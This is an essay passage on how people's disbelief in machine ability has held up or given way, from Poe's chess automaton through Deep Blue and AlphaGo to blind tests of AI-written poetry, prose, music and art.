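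Chess shows that this combination is possible and can last for decades. It doesn't show that literature will go the same way, because a chess game is a contest, and people enjoy contests between rivals with similar limits. They watch sprinters although cars are faster. Some readers may want a thriller much as they want a taxi, for what it does for them and not for who provides it.

### When people refuse a machine's help

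Researchers have mostly studied cases in which people want a good result and must choose between a person and an algorithm. The early experiments concern programs that recommend and predict, and were done before language models became familiar. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarizes six experiments with more than 56,000 participants. In one, the researchers showed people advertisements for advice from either a human or an algorithm. People were about equally likely to click on either for financial advice, but strongly preferred the human for dating advice. The researchers concluded that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, meaning open to interpretation and based on intuition.

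Castelo and colleagues explain this mostly by people's beliefs about what algorithms can do, rather than by their caring who does the work. Their participants thought that algorithms lacked the intuition and emotion that subjective tasks need. In another experiment, people relied less on an algorithm to predict a stock index when the researchers described the task as a matter of feelings rather than numerical indicators. The difference disappeared among participants who had first read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions. If those people had simply wanted a human, that information shouldn't have mattered.

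People distrust algorithms in some situations but not others. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people preferred algorithmic to human judgment in a variety of estimation and forecasting tasks. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a later review of 163 studies, which found that people tend to prefer AI when they both think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. Patients often choose a human doctor over a more accurate system because they feel that their circumstances are unique. They might want to be understood by someone, or they might suspect that the machine will overlook something.

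Zhang and Gosline ran an experiment that separates liking human work from disliking machine work. GPT-4 and ten professionals from a large consulting firm each wrote short advertisements for products such as an air fryer, and messages for campaigns such as one for recycling. Some of the 1,203 participants rated the texts without knowing who or what had written them, and others were told. In the blind ratings, GPT-4's texts averaged 5.29 out of 7 for satisfaction and the professionals' texts averaged 4.93. Knowing that a human expert wrote the professionals' texts raised their rating by 0.09 points and the price people said they would pay by about 20%. Knowing that AI wrote GPT-4's texts made no detectable difference to their ratings.

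Zhang and Gosline call this human favoritism rather than aversion to AI. The boost was real but small, about a quarter of GPT-4's lead in satisfaction. The word "expert" may also explain part of it. Telling participants in general terms that some of the writers were top professionals didn't raise the ratings, which counts against this explanation, but nobody rated a text labeled as the work of an ordinary person. Participants also had to imagine themselves as the seller, who mainly wants an advertisement that works, and few people read about products like air fryers to feel a connection with the writer.

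### Whether the preference is a fallback

Suppose a man says in 2015 that no machine will ever write a moving poem. In 2026 a machine's poem moves him in a blind test, and he says that he only ever cared about human poets. He may have switched to a claim that no machine could disprove. This possibility is the best reason to doubt the account, because someone who has just been proved wrong about what machines can do can always say that he prefers human work.

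If a reader changes his objection to machine poetry late in the argument and says he cares who wrote it, that is only weak evidence of bad faith. Until recently almost every poem had a human author, so he never had to find out whether he cared about the words or the person who wrote them. Arguments over forgery also show that many people cared who made a work long before machines could paint.

People who care who made a work can test their reason by applying it to work by humans. Someone who values effort should think a little less of "Yesterday", because Paul McCartney said the tune came to him in a dream. Someone who wants to hear from a real person should mind that a ghostwriter wrote a celebrity's memoir. If these cases don't bother them, they haven't yet given their real reason.

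Another way to test this preference is to tell people to assume the machine is better and ask again. Simon Friis and James Riley did this for jobs in a survey of 2,357 US adults, which Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* summarizes. Participants rated a sample from 940 occupations, first with AI as it is and then with AI that does the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations they supported automating rose from 30% to 58%. For the occupations that switched, the resistance had largely been about performance. For a small group, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, people still opposed automation however good the machine was. This is consistent with a stable preference, although it is easy to reject a hypothetical machine. A tougher test would put money at stake, for example by checking whether readers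 will pay more for a human's novel than for a machine's that they liked just as much.

Even careful researchers can struggle to tell from what people say whether they object to machines because of their values or because they expect worse results. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) sorted people's reasons into those about costs and benefits and those about rules or values. It counted "human interaction is better" as the second kind. But a participant who wrote that about a teacher might have meant that children learn more from people, which is a claim about results.

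### Complaints about money and consent

Some apparent doubts about machines' ability may really be about income or consent. An illustrator who has lost commissions to an image generator can sound self-interested if she says "it's taking my living", so she has a reason to say "it's soulless rubbish" instead, which sounds like a judgment about art. The two complaints are in some tension, because work that nobody wanted would take fewer commissions, but they can both be true if clients care more about price than quality.

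Some evidence of this comes from offices. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) reports a survey of 2,400 office workers and executives, conducted by Workplace Intelligence and Writer, a company that sells AI. 29% of employees admitted to undermining their company's AI strategy, and 30% of those said their main motive was fear of losing their job to AI. The survey counted even using unapproved tools as sabotage, but some people had deliberately produced poor work to make AI look ineffective. Presumably at least some of them did so because they feared that AI was effective.

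Artists and writers have often stated their grievances more directly. Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won terms that stop studios from treating AI output as a writer's source material or requiring writers to use AI. These terms protect credit and pay, and would be pointless if AI were useless for scripts. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, a complaint that didn't depend on how well its models write.

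## Chess and Go: what happened to the disbelief when machines won

Claims about what machines can't do are easier to check in board games than in art or conversation. The rules determine who won, the predictions are in print, and many of the people who made them lived to comment on the result. One of the earliest such claims was about a fraudulent chess machine.

### Poe and the chess automaton

In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen presented a life-size figure in Turkish dress that sat at a cabinet, played chess and usually won. Its owners toured Europe and America with it for decades, while a series of strong players hid in the cabinet and chose its moves. Edgar Allan Poe watched it in Richmond, Virginia, when Johann Maelzel owned it. He argued in *Maelzel's Chess Player*, published in the Southern Literary Messenger in 1836, that a person must be operating it.

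Some of Poe's detective work was good. That June, the New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player* reported that Maelzel had an attendant named Schlumberger with no obvious duties. Nobody saw Schlumberger during a game, and when he fell ill in Richmond, the exhibitions stopped. Poe wrongly thought the hidden man watched the board through gauze in the figure's chest. *E. A. Poe and the Turk*, by the chess blogger batgirl, credits him with getting most things right except how the player controlled the figure.

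But Poe also thought he could prove his point without this evidence. He accepted that Charles Babbage's calculating machine could work, because each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, no move follows necessarily from another, since the opponent is free to choose. Poe concluded that there is "no analogy, whatever" between Babbage's machine and Maelzel's chess player (quoted in Ellison, 2017, *Poe Exposes Maelzel’s Automated Chess Player, Part II*).

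The argument fails because a machine can play without being given the course of the game in advance. It only needs a rule that gives a move for any position, and that rule can be as fixed as the rules of arithmetic. Babbage, who had lost to the automaton in London, later wrote that a machine could play any game of skill.

Poe also took the automaton's occasional losses as evidence that it wasn't a machine, which now looks very odd. He thought a pure machine would always win, because anyone who discovered how to make a machine play chess could extend the same principle until it won every game. But a program can choose sensible moves without being able to find the best ones. Mac Hack, a program written at MIT, was the first to play against people in a tournament, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. It drew one game and lost four, according to *MacHack Attack*. Unlike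 Poe, later doubters took such failures as evidence that machines couldn't play chess.

### What Dreyfus said about chess programs

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus compared this forecast with the results so far. In 1960 a program by Simon and two colleagues had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess."

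That sentence describes the programs of 1965, but people have remembered Dreyfus as saying something much stronger. Chess Programming Wiki's *Mac Hack* quotes Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the program, recalling that Dreyfus said computers would never be any good at chess. *MacHack Attack* says he claimed that no program could beat a ten-year-old. CASTAC, an anthropology blog, says he believed that a computer couldn't beat even a child. In 1972 Dreyfus complained that the writer Alvin Toffler had misread him in a similar way, and said he had only been reporting the state of the art.

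His complaint was fair about the sentence but less fair about the rest of the paper, which does argue for a limit. Dreyfus thought that a chess player first "zeroes in" on a promising part of the board, guided by a vague awareness of the whole position, and only then counts out particular moves. A computer can count, but the possibilities multiply too fast for it to cover them all. Programmers therefore wrote rules of thumb for choosing moves to examine and judging the resulting positions, using notions such as danger. Whether one piece is in danger can depend on whether others are, so Dreyfus expected a really good definition of danger to be circular. At that point the limits of such a program would be "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice". He thought Go, like chess, needs intuition about the whole board. He allowed that a person who zeroed in and left the counting to a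 machine would be a formidable opponent.

In 1967 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, arranged for Dreyfus to play Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. Papert was not a neutral witness. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), his reply to Dreyfus, was subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies" and made fun of Dreyfus's doubts about a robot that could play ping-pong. Dreyfus's own text is a better guide to his views, since much of what people repeat about him comes from those who enjoyed his defeat.

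Dreyfus accepted his loss to Mac Hack. In 1972 he called the program reasonably competent and himself a rank amateur, but he added that it had lost all its tournament games in the past two years and seemed to have stopped improving. He said this was what one would expect, given the limits of digital computers. His loss had not refuted that view, because a win over a weak player is little evidence of how far chess programs can go. Thirty years of further progress refuted it, and Simon's forecast came true thirty years late.

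### Levy's bet

In August 1968, at a party in Edinburgh, the Scottish chess champion David Levy beat John McCarthy, the computer scientist who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls thinking that McCarthy didn't realize how much there was in chess. Levy had easily beaten a chess program a few weeks earlier. He bet £500, more than half his annual salary, that no program would beat him by the end of August 1978. Other AI researchers, including Papert, joined the bet and raised the stakes to £1,250.

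Levy beat a program called Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½ in Toronto in 1978. The program could calculate only a few moves ahead, so he followed longer plans that it could not recognize. In the fourth game he grew confident and tried sharp tactical play, and the program won.

McCarthy sent a check and a letter saying he didn't mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and he was sorry that the real progress had come from brute force, a fairly dumb search through enormous numbers of positions. This is the claim that machines merely imitate intelligence, but McCarthy had spent his career trying to build intelligent machines, so neither wounded pride nor a belief in human specialness is likely to explain it. He might have been consoling himself for a lost bet, but he was still making the claim in 1997, when he compared computer chess to what genetics would have been if geneticists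 had devoted themselves to breeding racing fruit flies.

In 1973 Levy wrote that he would win even if the bet ran for another ten years, and that an electronic world champion "belongs only in the pages of a science fiction book". He was right about the ten years. He won another bet in 1984, and no program beat him in a match until December 1989, when IBM's future Deep Blue team brought its earlier machine, Deep Thought, to London. He predicted that he would lose 4–0, and he did. By then he had also abandoned his forecast about a world champion. In an *Omni* interview reprinted in Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be*, he said he was sure a computer would become a "terrifyingly good world champion". He had been impressed, among other things, when a program sacrificed a piece for a long-term advantage just after he had told the audience he would be very surprised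 to see it.

Levy changed his mind before the decisive result, on the evidence of the games. He could do this easily because he had said that chess was hard and that programmers were making slow progress, not that chess needed some special human quality.

### Hofstadter, Kasparov and Deep Blue

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that there would never be a chess program that could beat every human player. He thought a program that strong would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game, saying that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

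Garry Kasparov said something similar in 1989, after beating Deep Thought 2–0. He said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history and people, and that this was impossible. By then, experts were less sure that a computer could never beat the champion. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel in 1984 had failed to agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, but computer wins over two respected grandmasters in 1989 made the goal seem within reach.

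Kasparov first played Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. He lost the opening game, then won three and drew two to win the match 4–2. In the New York rematch, he won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. He then lost the sixth game, a short one, and with it the match.

Deep Blue searched through its own possible moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line based on the pieces and on thousands of other features that its designers had defined with help from grandmasters, such as the safety of the king. It then chose the move that led to the best score for its side if both players made their best moves.

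Suppose White has two moves, A and B, and positive scores are good for White. After A, Black can reach a position worth +3 or one worth −1. After B, Black can reach +1 or +2. Black would answer A with the −1 reply and B with the +1 reply, so White should play B even though A could lead to +3.

A typical position has about 35 legal moves. Looking six moves ahead for both sides means examining 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸ positions, which would take more than 500 years at 200 million a second. But a program can skip most of them. In the example, once it knows that B is worth +1, it can abandon A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1, because the opponent's other replies can't raise A's value. If the program always looks at the best moves first, this shortcut reduces the total to about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion positions, which takes 18 seconds. Real programs don't order moves perfectly, but they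 come close enough for the method to work. Dreyfus was right that the number of positions grows rapidly, but fast hardware and this shortcut were enough to deal with it.

Chess computers of the time were known for grabbing pawns and pieces, so when Kasparov offered Deep Blue a chance to win pawns in the second game of their rematch, he expected it to take them and give him a counterattack. Instead, it made a quiet move that left him with almost nothing useful to do. He didn't believe a machine would play like this and suggested that a person had intervened, comparing the move to the "hand of God" goal that Diego Maradona scored with his fist. He resigned in a position that analysts soon found he could probably have drawn. IBM denied cheating, but it didn't hand over the machine's records when he asked and published them only later. It also turned down another match.

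Much as Poe had, Kasparov inferred a hidden human from play that seemed unlike a machine's, but by his time machines could play that way. In *Deep Thinking* (2017), he wrote that for twenty years he had answered "I don't know" when people asked whether Deep Blue had cheated, and that his answer was now no. He still criticized IBM's conduct.

Garry Kasparov's opinion of Deep Blue's intelligence fell over time. After losing a game to it in 1996, he wrote in *Time* that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence" in the machine, though a weird and inflexible kind. In 2010 he wrote that Deep Blue had been intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is, and that losing to a $10 million alarm clock hadn't made him feel any better. He had evidently dropped his earlier idea that a machine able to beat him could also write great plays.

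Hofstadter gave up his prediction before Deep Blue had won a match. In February 1996 he told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized it didn't. Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, he said, but a machine could play chess without thinking deeply. This is a clear example of the AI effect, and it was a reasonable response. Hofstadter had said in advance that a champion program would be able to talk about poetry, and Deep Blue couldn't discuss either poetry or chess. He was more troubled by programs that composed music.

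Kasparov's loss settled the question for some people. Monty Newborn, who had organized computer chess tournaments since 1970, says in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Monty Newborn* (2013) that as a scientist he regarded the loss as "the end of the experiment".

Many players then fell back on the weaker claim that a person with a machine would beat a machine alone. This was true for some years. Kasparov promoted tournaments for such teams, and Levy reasonably said in 2005 that a top grandmaster with a program was much stronger than either by itself. People often repeated the claim as though it would always be true, but the human partner had less and less to add as engines improved.

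### Go and the hundred-year forecast

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Deep Blue's method didn't work for Go because a typical position offers about 250 moves, compared with 35 in chess, and counting material isn't a simple way to score an unfinished game. Two months after Kasparov's defeat, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go, "maybe even longer". In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that it would take another ten years.

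It took less than two. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks in place of hand-written scores. One network studied some 30 million positions from games between strong human players and learned to predict their moves. The program then improved by playing against versions of itself, and a second network learned from those games to estimate who would win from a given position. In a real game, AlphaGo searched ahead as Deep Blue had, but it used the first network to select moves to examine and the second to help evaluate the positions they led to. This division of labor looks rather like the zeroing in and counting out that Dreyfus described. He had written that significant progress on games such as Go would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort, but AlphaGo ran on ordinary digital ones.

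In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the century, studied those games and was confident that he was better. He said the only question was whether he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He may well have been right about the version he had studied, but AlphaGo had another five months to train before their match. Shortly before it began, after DeepMind explained how the program worked, he said he was a little nervous and might not win by as much as 5–0.

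AlphaGo beat Lee Se-dol 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016 (전, 2026, *Lee Se-dol to hold AI rematch in Seoul*). Lee's losses didn't immediately end the claim that a machine couldn't beat the best players. After the first game, Ke Jie, a Chinese player then ranked first in the world, wrote that AlphaGo might beat Lee but couldn't beat Ke himself. AlphaGo beat Ke 3–0 in May 2017. Ke said that it had still seemed quite human the year before and now played like a god of Go.

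### Why people called move 37 creative

In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's stones. Players had long considered such a move too high so early in the game, because it lets the opponent take solid territory along the side. One English-language commentator thought it was a mistake, and the other, the professional Michael Redmond, couldn't tell whether it was good. Fan Hui said it wasn't a human move and called it beautiful. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. The stone later worked well with others across the board, and AlphaGo won the game.

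DeepMind's records help to explain why people called AlphaGo's move creative and not just strong. The network trained on human games put the chance of a human playing it at about one in 10,000, so a program that only reproduced human habits would almost never have played it. AlphaGo chose it because the rest of the system rated the resulting positions highly. AlphaGo qualifies as creative if creativity is, as Pearson, Dennis and Cheong propose, an ability to produce new, valuable and surprising things.

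AlphaGo had started from human games, so one can still object that its raw material was human. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned only from the rules and from playing against itself, so it wasn't recombining what people had done, whatever one says about language models. It beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

In a 2017 documentary, Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities, until move 37 of their match convinced him it was creative. Kasparov's view of Deep Blue changed in the opposite direction. Differences between the machines are probably part of the reason. People could follow how Deep Blue reached its moves and see nothing that resembled thinking, whereas nobody had written down what AlphaGo's networks had learned about Go. That makes AlphaGo harder to dismiss as a calculator, but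 not knowing how a machine works is a poor reason to credit it with insight.

A later discovery supports people who suspect that these programs lack something. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go engine stronger than any human. It learned to build a ring of stones around one of KataGo's groups, and KataGo often failed to detect the danger until too late. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it lost to human amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Most human players would have noticed that the group was in trouble, so KataGo can beat every professional in an ordinary game and still lack knowledge that people pick up early. Doubters can fairly say that it doesn't understand Go as people do, but this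 doesn't show that it plays any worse than they do.

### How the players responded

Lee retired in November 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that losing to AI had felt like the collapse of his whole world. The loss hurt him because he did not doubt the result or the machine's ability.

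Lee's statements on the tenth anniversary are calmer. The Korea Herald's *Rivals reunite in Seoul a decade after AlphaGo showdown* (2026) reports his meeting that April with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Lee said AlphaGo had made human players feel like frogs in a well, who mistake their patch of sky for the whole, and that the core concepts of Go had changed since. He also warned against losing control of AI. At the same meeting, he called the match a turning point in his life and wondered how people can keep the initiative in thinking, according to 세계일보's *이세돌-데미스 하사비스, 알파고 대국 이후 10년만 재회* (2026).

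The Korea Herald's *Lee Se-dol returns to build with AI, not battle it* (2026) describes a product demonstration in March at which Lee used voice commands to have a startup's AI system build a Go program in about 20 minutes. He judged that the program was probably stronger than the AlphaGo he had faced. Its strength came from an existing open-source engine that the system had plugged in, but the demonstration still shows how ordinary superhuman Go has become. Lee also said that every move in the history of Go had contained a player's personality and emotions, that AI has neither, and that the human game can therefore continue.

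That last remark could mean that AlphaGo merely imitates, or it could be about what he values in Go. The second reading fits better, since he has called AlphaGo creative and doesn't suggest that emotion would make its moves stronger. Spectators seem to value the same thing, since human chess is still popular.

Professionals now take the machines' superiority for granted. Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, but he received a two-stone handicap. International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026) quotes him as saying before the match that it is "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game. Pelrine's trick is an exception, though it exploits a particular flaw and doesn't require playing better Go. After the match, Shin said his win didn't compare with the one game Lee had taken from AlphaGo on equal terms.

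Researchers have measured how much human Go players learned from the machines. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and three colleagues reported on 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after KataGo's preferred move. A smaller difference meant a better decision. On this measure, the quality of professional play hardly changed for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these new moves tended to be better than earlier novelties.

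The measure counts agreement with KataGo as quality, so part of the rise must come from players memorizing the openings that engines recommend. These players are still learning to play better, because engines beat human players. One such opening move is an early invasion of the corner at the point three lines from each edge. Teachers used to warn pupils against it, but professionals took it up after AlphaGo and its successors played it often. Researchers led by Sukwoong Choi found that younger professionals gained more from AI than older ones. 서울신문's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해* (2026) reports Lee saying that AI has also widened the gap in skill, because the top players make better use of it.

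Chess players had trained with engines since before Deep Blue, and they also learned from the newer kind of program. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess from the rules in 2017 and beat Stockfish, then among the strongest engines, without losing any of their 100 games. Kasparov, who had compared Deep Blue to an alarm clock, wrote that he was pleased to see AlphaZero play in a dynamic style much like his own. Researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere later extracted ideas from AlphaZero that don't appear in human games and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. The study had only four participants and no comparison group, so it doesn't prove much. But grandmasters were studying AlphaZero for ideas that people had missed, which makes it hard to describe the system as merely imitating chess players.

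### How far the pattern goes

People quickly stopped claiming that machines couldn't win at chess or Go once a machine had won on equal terms. Kasparov's suspicion and Ke's boast are the main exceptions, and each concerned a particular match. No serious player now argues that people are better at either game. If people were willing to deny anything to protect their pride, some would still deny that machines play better, but the score made that too difficult.

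After machines won, doubters often switched to claiming that the machines were merely imitating thought, though less regularly than the usual story has it. Hofstadter and Kasparov made this claim after a machine's success, but McCarthy had made it nearly twenty years before Deep Blue's victory, and Lee abandoned it when he saw AlphaGo play. Levy seems never to have relied on it. These cases are also famous mostly because somebody turned out to be wrong. Doubters who made modest predictions and were right, as Levy was in 1978, attract less attention, and so do the optimists who expected a computer champion by 1967.

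Chess and Go can tell us only a limited amount about writing or art. In 1957 Simon also predicted that within ten years a computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". His chess forecast came true on a known afternoon in New York, but nobody can say when the music forecast came true, or show that it hasn't, because critics disagree and there is no rule for how many of them must accept the music.

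## Writing, art and music: whether people judge the work or its maker

Critics may never agree on whether Simon's music forecast came true, but in a blind test the maker's identity can't affect a listener's verdict. A label experiment changes only the stated maker, so any difference in the ratings must come from the label. Comparing results from the two methods helps show how much of people's low opinion of machine art comes from the art itself. A program by the composer David Cope led musicians to run informal blind tests long before ChatGPT.

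### David Cope's program and Douglas Hofstadter

In the early 1980s Cope, who taught music at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was stuck on an opera he had agreed to write. He put it off by starting to write a program that would imitate his style and provoke him into composing. The program became Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI, and he later gave it works by Bach, Chopin, Mozart and others to imitate.

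EMI chopped a composer's pieces into fragments and reassembled them. Hofstadter explains in *Sounds Like Bach* that two rules kept the result coherent. Each voice had to flow from moment to moment much as it did in the originals, and each fragment had to go in a position like the one it came from. He compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where neighboring pieces must fit together and the picture must also make sense.

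In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard the pianist Winifred Kerner play three pieces in the style of Bach. One was by Bach, one by the program EMI and one by Steve Larson, a music professor. According to *Algorithmic Music* (Garcia, 2015), the audience took EMI's piece for the real Bach and Larson's for the computer's. Larson found it "very disconcerting" that a program could dupe people. Critics had complained that EMI's first album, played by a computer-controlled piano, sounded stiff. Because Kerner played all three pieces, the audience lost stiff playing as an important clue to which piece was the computer's.

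The result is famous, but it was a single vote on three pieces, and an audience guessing at random would pick EMI's piece as the Bach one time in three. Other informal tests had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity* (Hutson, 2016) describes a guessing game that Cope used to play with EMI's music and real works. Most people who weren't musicians were right about half the time, and most musicians did only slightly better, though nobody studied this formally. Hofstadter also let audiences vote at his many lectures about EMI, and usually about two thirds of them recognized the real Bach. But at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, nearly all the composition and theory faculty thought EMI's mazurka was by Chopin and the real Chopin was by the computer.

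In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter imagined a cheap, mass-produced music box that turned out new pieces worthy of Chopin or Bach, and called the idea "a grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit". In 1995 he played through a mazurka composed by the program EMI at his piano. It seemed to him slightly nostalgic, a bit Polish and not emotionally empty, although the program had never heard a note or had an emotion. He found this humiliating, even nightmarish, and was surprised that hardly anyone in his lecture audiences seemed upset.

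Few people can have had a stronger motive than Hofstadter to deny what EMI had done, because he had thought of music as "the ultimate inner sanctum of the human spirit". He could have dismissed the mazurka as trivial, but he wrote that this would have been cowardly and dishonest. His strong wish for humans to be special made the evidence painful but didn't make him reject it. His audiences heard the same music and mostly didn't mind.

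In his gloomier moods, Hofstadter drew three possible conclusions from EMI: that Chopin, music or the human mind was shallower than he had thought. Deciding that music needs less depth than it seemed to would be an example of the AI effect, and he had calmly concluded the same about chess in 1996. It was much harder with music because he would have had to reconsider everything he had ever felt while listening to Chopin. For a while he took some comfort in the idea that EMI was only imitating, since it depended on the styles of earlier composers. But he admitted to the *New York Times* that this wasn't much comfort, because human music might also consist largely of borrowed riffs. Cope had no such worries. When Garcia asked him whether computers were creative, he said yes, "a million times yes", and added that creativity is simple compared with consciousness and intelligence.

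Hofstadter remained skeptical of AI for many years, and *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* describes his energetic criticism of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *Doug Hofstadter*, a 2023 episode of her podcast, Kim asked him about the latest systems. He said he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. He described it as traumatic when "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing".

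He also argued from his long-held belief that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time. The words of systems such as ChatGPT increasingly did this, so he felt he had to grant that they meant something. In his view, meaning implied ideas, and ideas implied thinking and some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far along it current systems were. The steps can be challenged, especially the last, because something might think without being conscious. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023) quotes him as nonetheless calling it "a deep mistake" to treat such systems as perfectly reliable authorities about a world they know only through text.

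Hofstadter told Kim that the new systems made him feel diminished, and that perhaps the human mind was less mysterious than he had imagined. This is close to the conclusion he had dreaded most in the 1990s. His change of mind is weak evidence about whether language models think, but it shows that a person can come to accept a conclusion they hate.

### Blind tests of poems and prose

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published a much larger test of poetry. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, already an old model, for poems in the styles of ten well-known English-language poets, and didn't select the best results. In their first experiment, 1,634 people each judged five poems by one of the poets and five imitations. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

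In their second experiment, people rated ten poems on qualities such as beauty and meaning. Five were by ChatGPT, and the others were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and Dorothea Lasky, a living American poet. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalyzed the ratings of the 230 participants who weren't told who wrote the poems. (This is Zihan Chen, not the philosopher who argues that AI already has general intelligence.) These readers rated how good each poem was from 1 to 7, giving ChatGPT's poems an average of 5.30 and the human poems 4.18.

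Few critics would rank ChatGPT 3.5 above Shakespeare. Porter and Machery suggest that their readers, who were mostly not experts, liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand, and mistook the difficulty of the human poems for a machine's incoherence. The Villanova researchers explained readers' preference for ChatGPT's short stories similarly. If these explanations are right, the ratings measure how much people enjoy a poem at first reading, and a reader who spent a month with Eliot might rank the poems differently. Still, ordinary readers did not find the machine's poems flat and lifeless, as some people might have predicted.

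Trained readers can notice things in writing that others miss. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) had AI models and human writers imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. The writers had a Master of Fine Arts degree, the usual American qualification in creative writing. Readers compared pairs of passages without knowing who had written them. Some readers had the same degree, and the others were college-educated members of the public. When the models worked only from a prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers were much more positive about the AI passages.

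The researchers then fine-tuned a model for each author by training it further on that author's books. Both groups now preferred the AI's passages, the general readers by a wider margin. AI detectors flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones.

So the trained readers were right, at least by their standards, that ordinary AI prose was worse, but they would have been wrong to think it always would be. The result doesn't show that AI writes better than the 50 authors, because the contest tested only imitation, and the fine-tuned models had the advantage of training on the books being imitated. A novelist who imitates badly may still write beautifully in her own voice, which the contest didn't measure.

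Music generators have improved greatly since EMI. In 2025 the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries and reported that 97% couldn't tell which of three tracks AI had generated. The figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because someone guessing at random on each track would get at least one wrong 87.5% of the time.

### The AI Art Turing Test

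In late 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander posted 50 pictures and asked his readers which ones people had made. He included 24 well-regarded human works, from fifteenth-century panel paintings to recent digital illustrations. The other 26 were AI-generated pictures submitted by people who make AI art. Alexander rejected AI pictures with obvious defects such as malformed hands, so the test shows how good selected AI pictures can look, not how good a typical one is.

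More than 11,000 people took the test, and the median score was 60%. They judged 63% of the human pictures to be human-made, but also 42% of the AI pictures. People who described art as their job or greatest passion did better, but still averaged only 67%. At the end, participants were asked to name their favorite picture and to rate AI art "on an artistic level" from 1 to 5.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng used these answers to study how liking a picture relates to believing that a person made it. Among the 9,152 people who named a favorite and had judged it, 77% thought it was human-made, compared with 55% of the other participants judging the same pictures. After allowing for how human each picture looked to everyone, and for how readily each participant said "human", people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favorite. If half of all viewers think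 a landscape is human-made, about 72% of those who named it their favorite will think so.

The link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it was as strong for AI pictures as for human ones, and it held for people who had seen none of the pictures before. This suggests that people weren't simply recognizing good human paintings. Liking a picture was a slightly misleading guide to its origin, since 56% of the favorites were AI-made, compared with 52% of the other pictures the same people judged.

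Even people who disliked AI art often picked it as their favorite. Among those who gave AI art the lowest rating, 47% had an AI-made favorite, and 80% of these people believed that a person had made it. Among those who gave it the highest rating, 60% had an AI-made favorite, and 56% of them thought it was human-made. The group that disliked AI art most was also the most accurate overall, with 64% of answers right, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. Someone can object to AI art because companies trained AI on artists' work without permission and still like how it looks, so choosing an AI picture by mistake isn't hypocritical.

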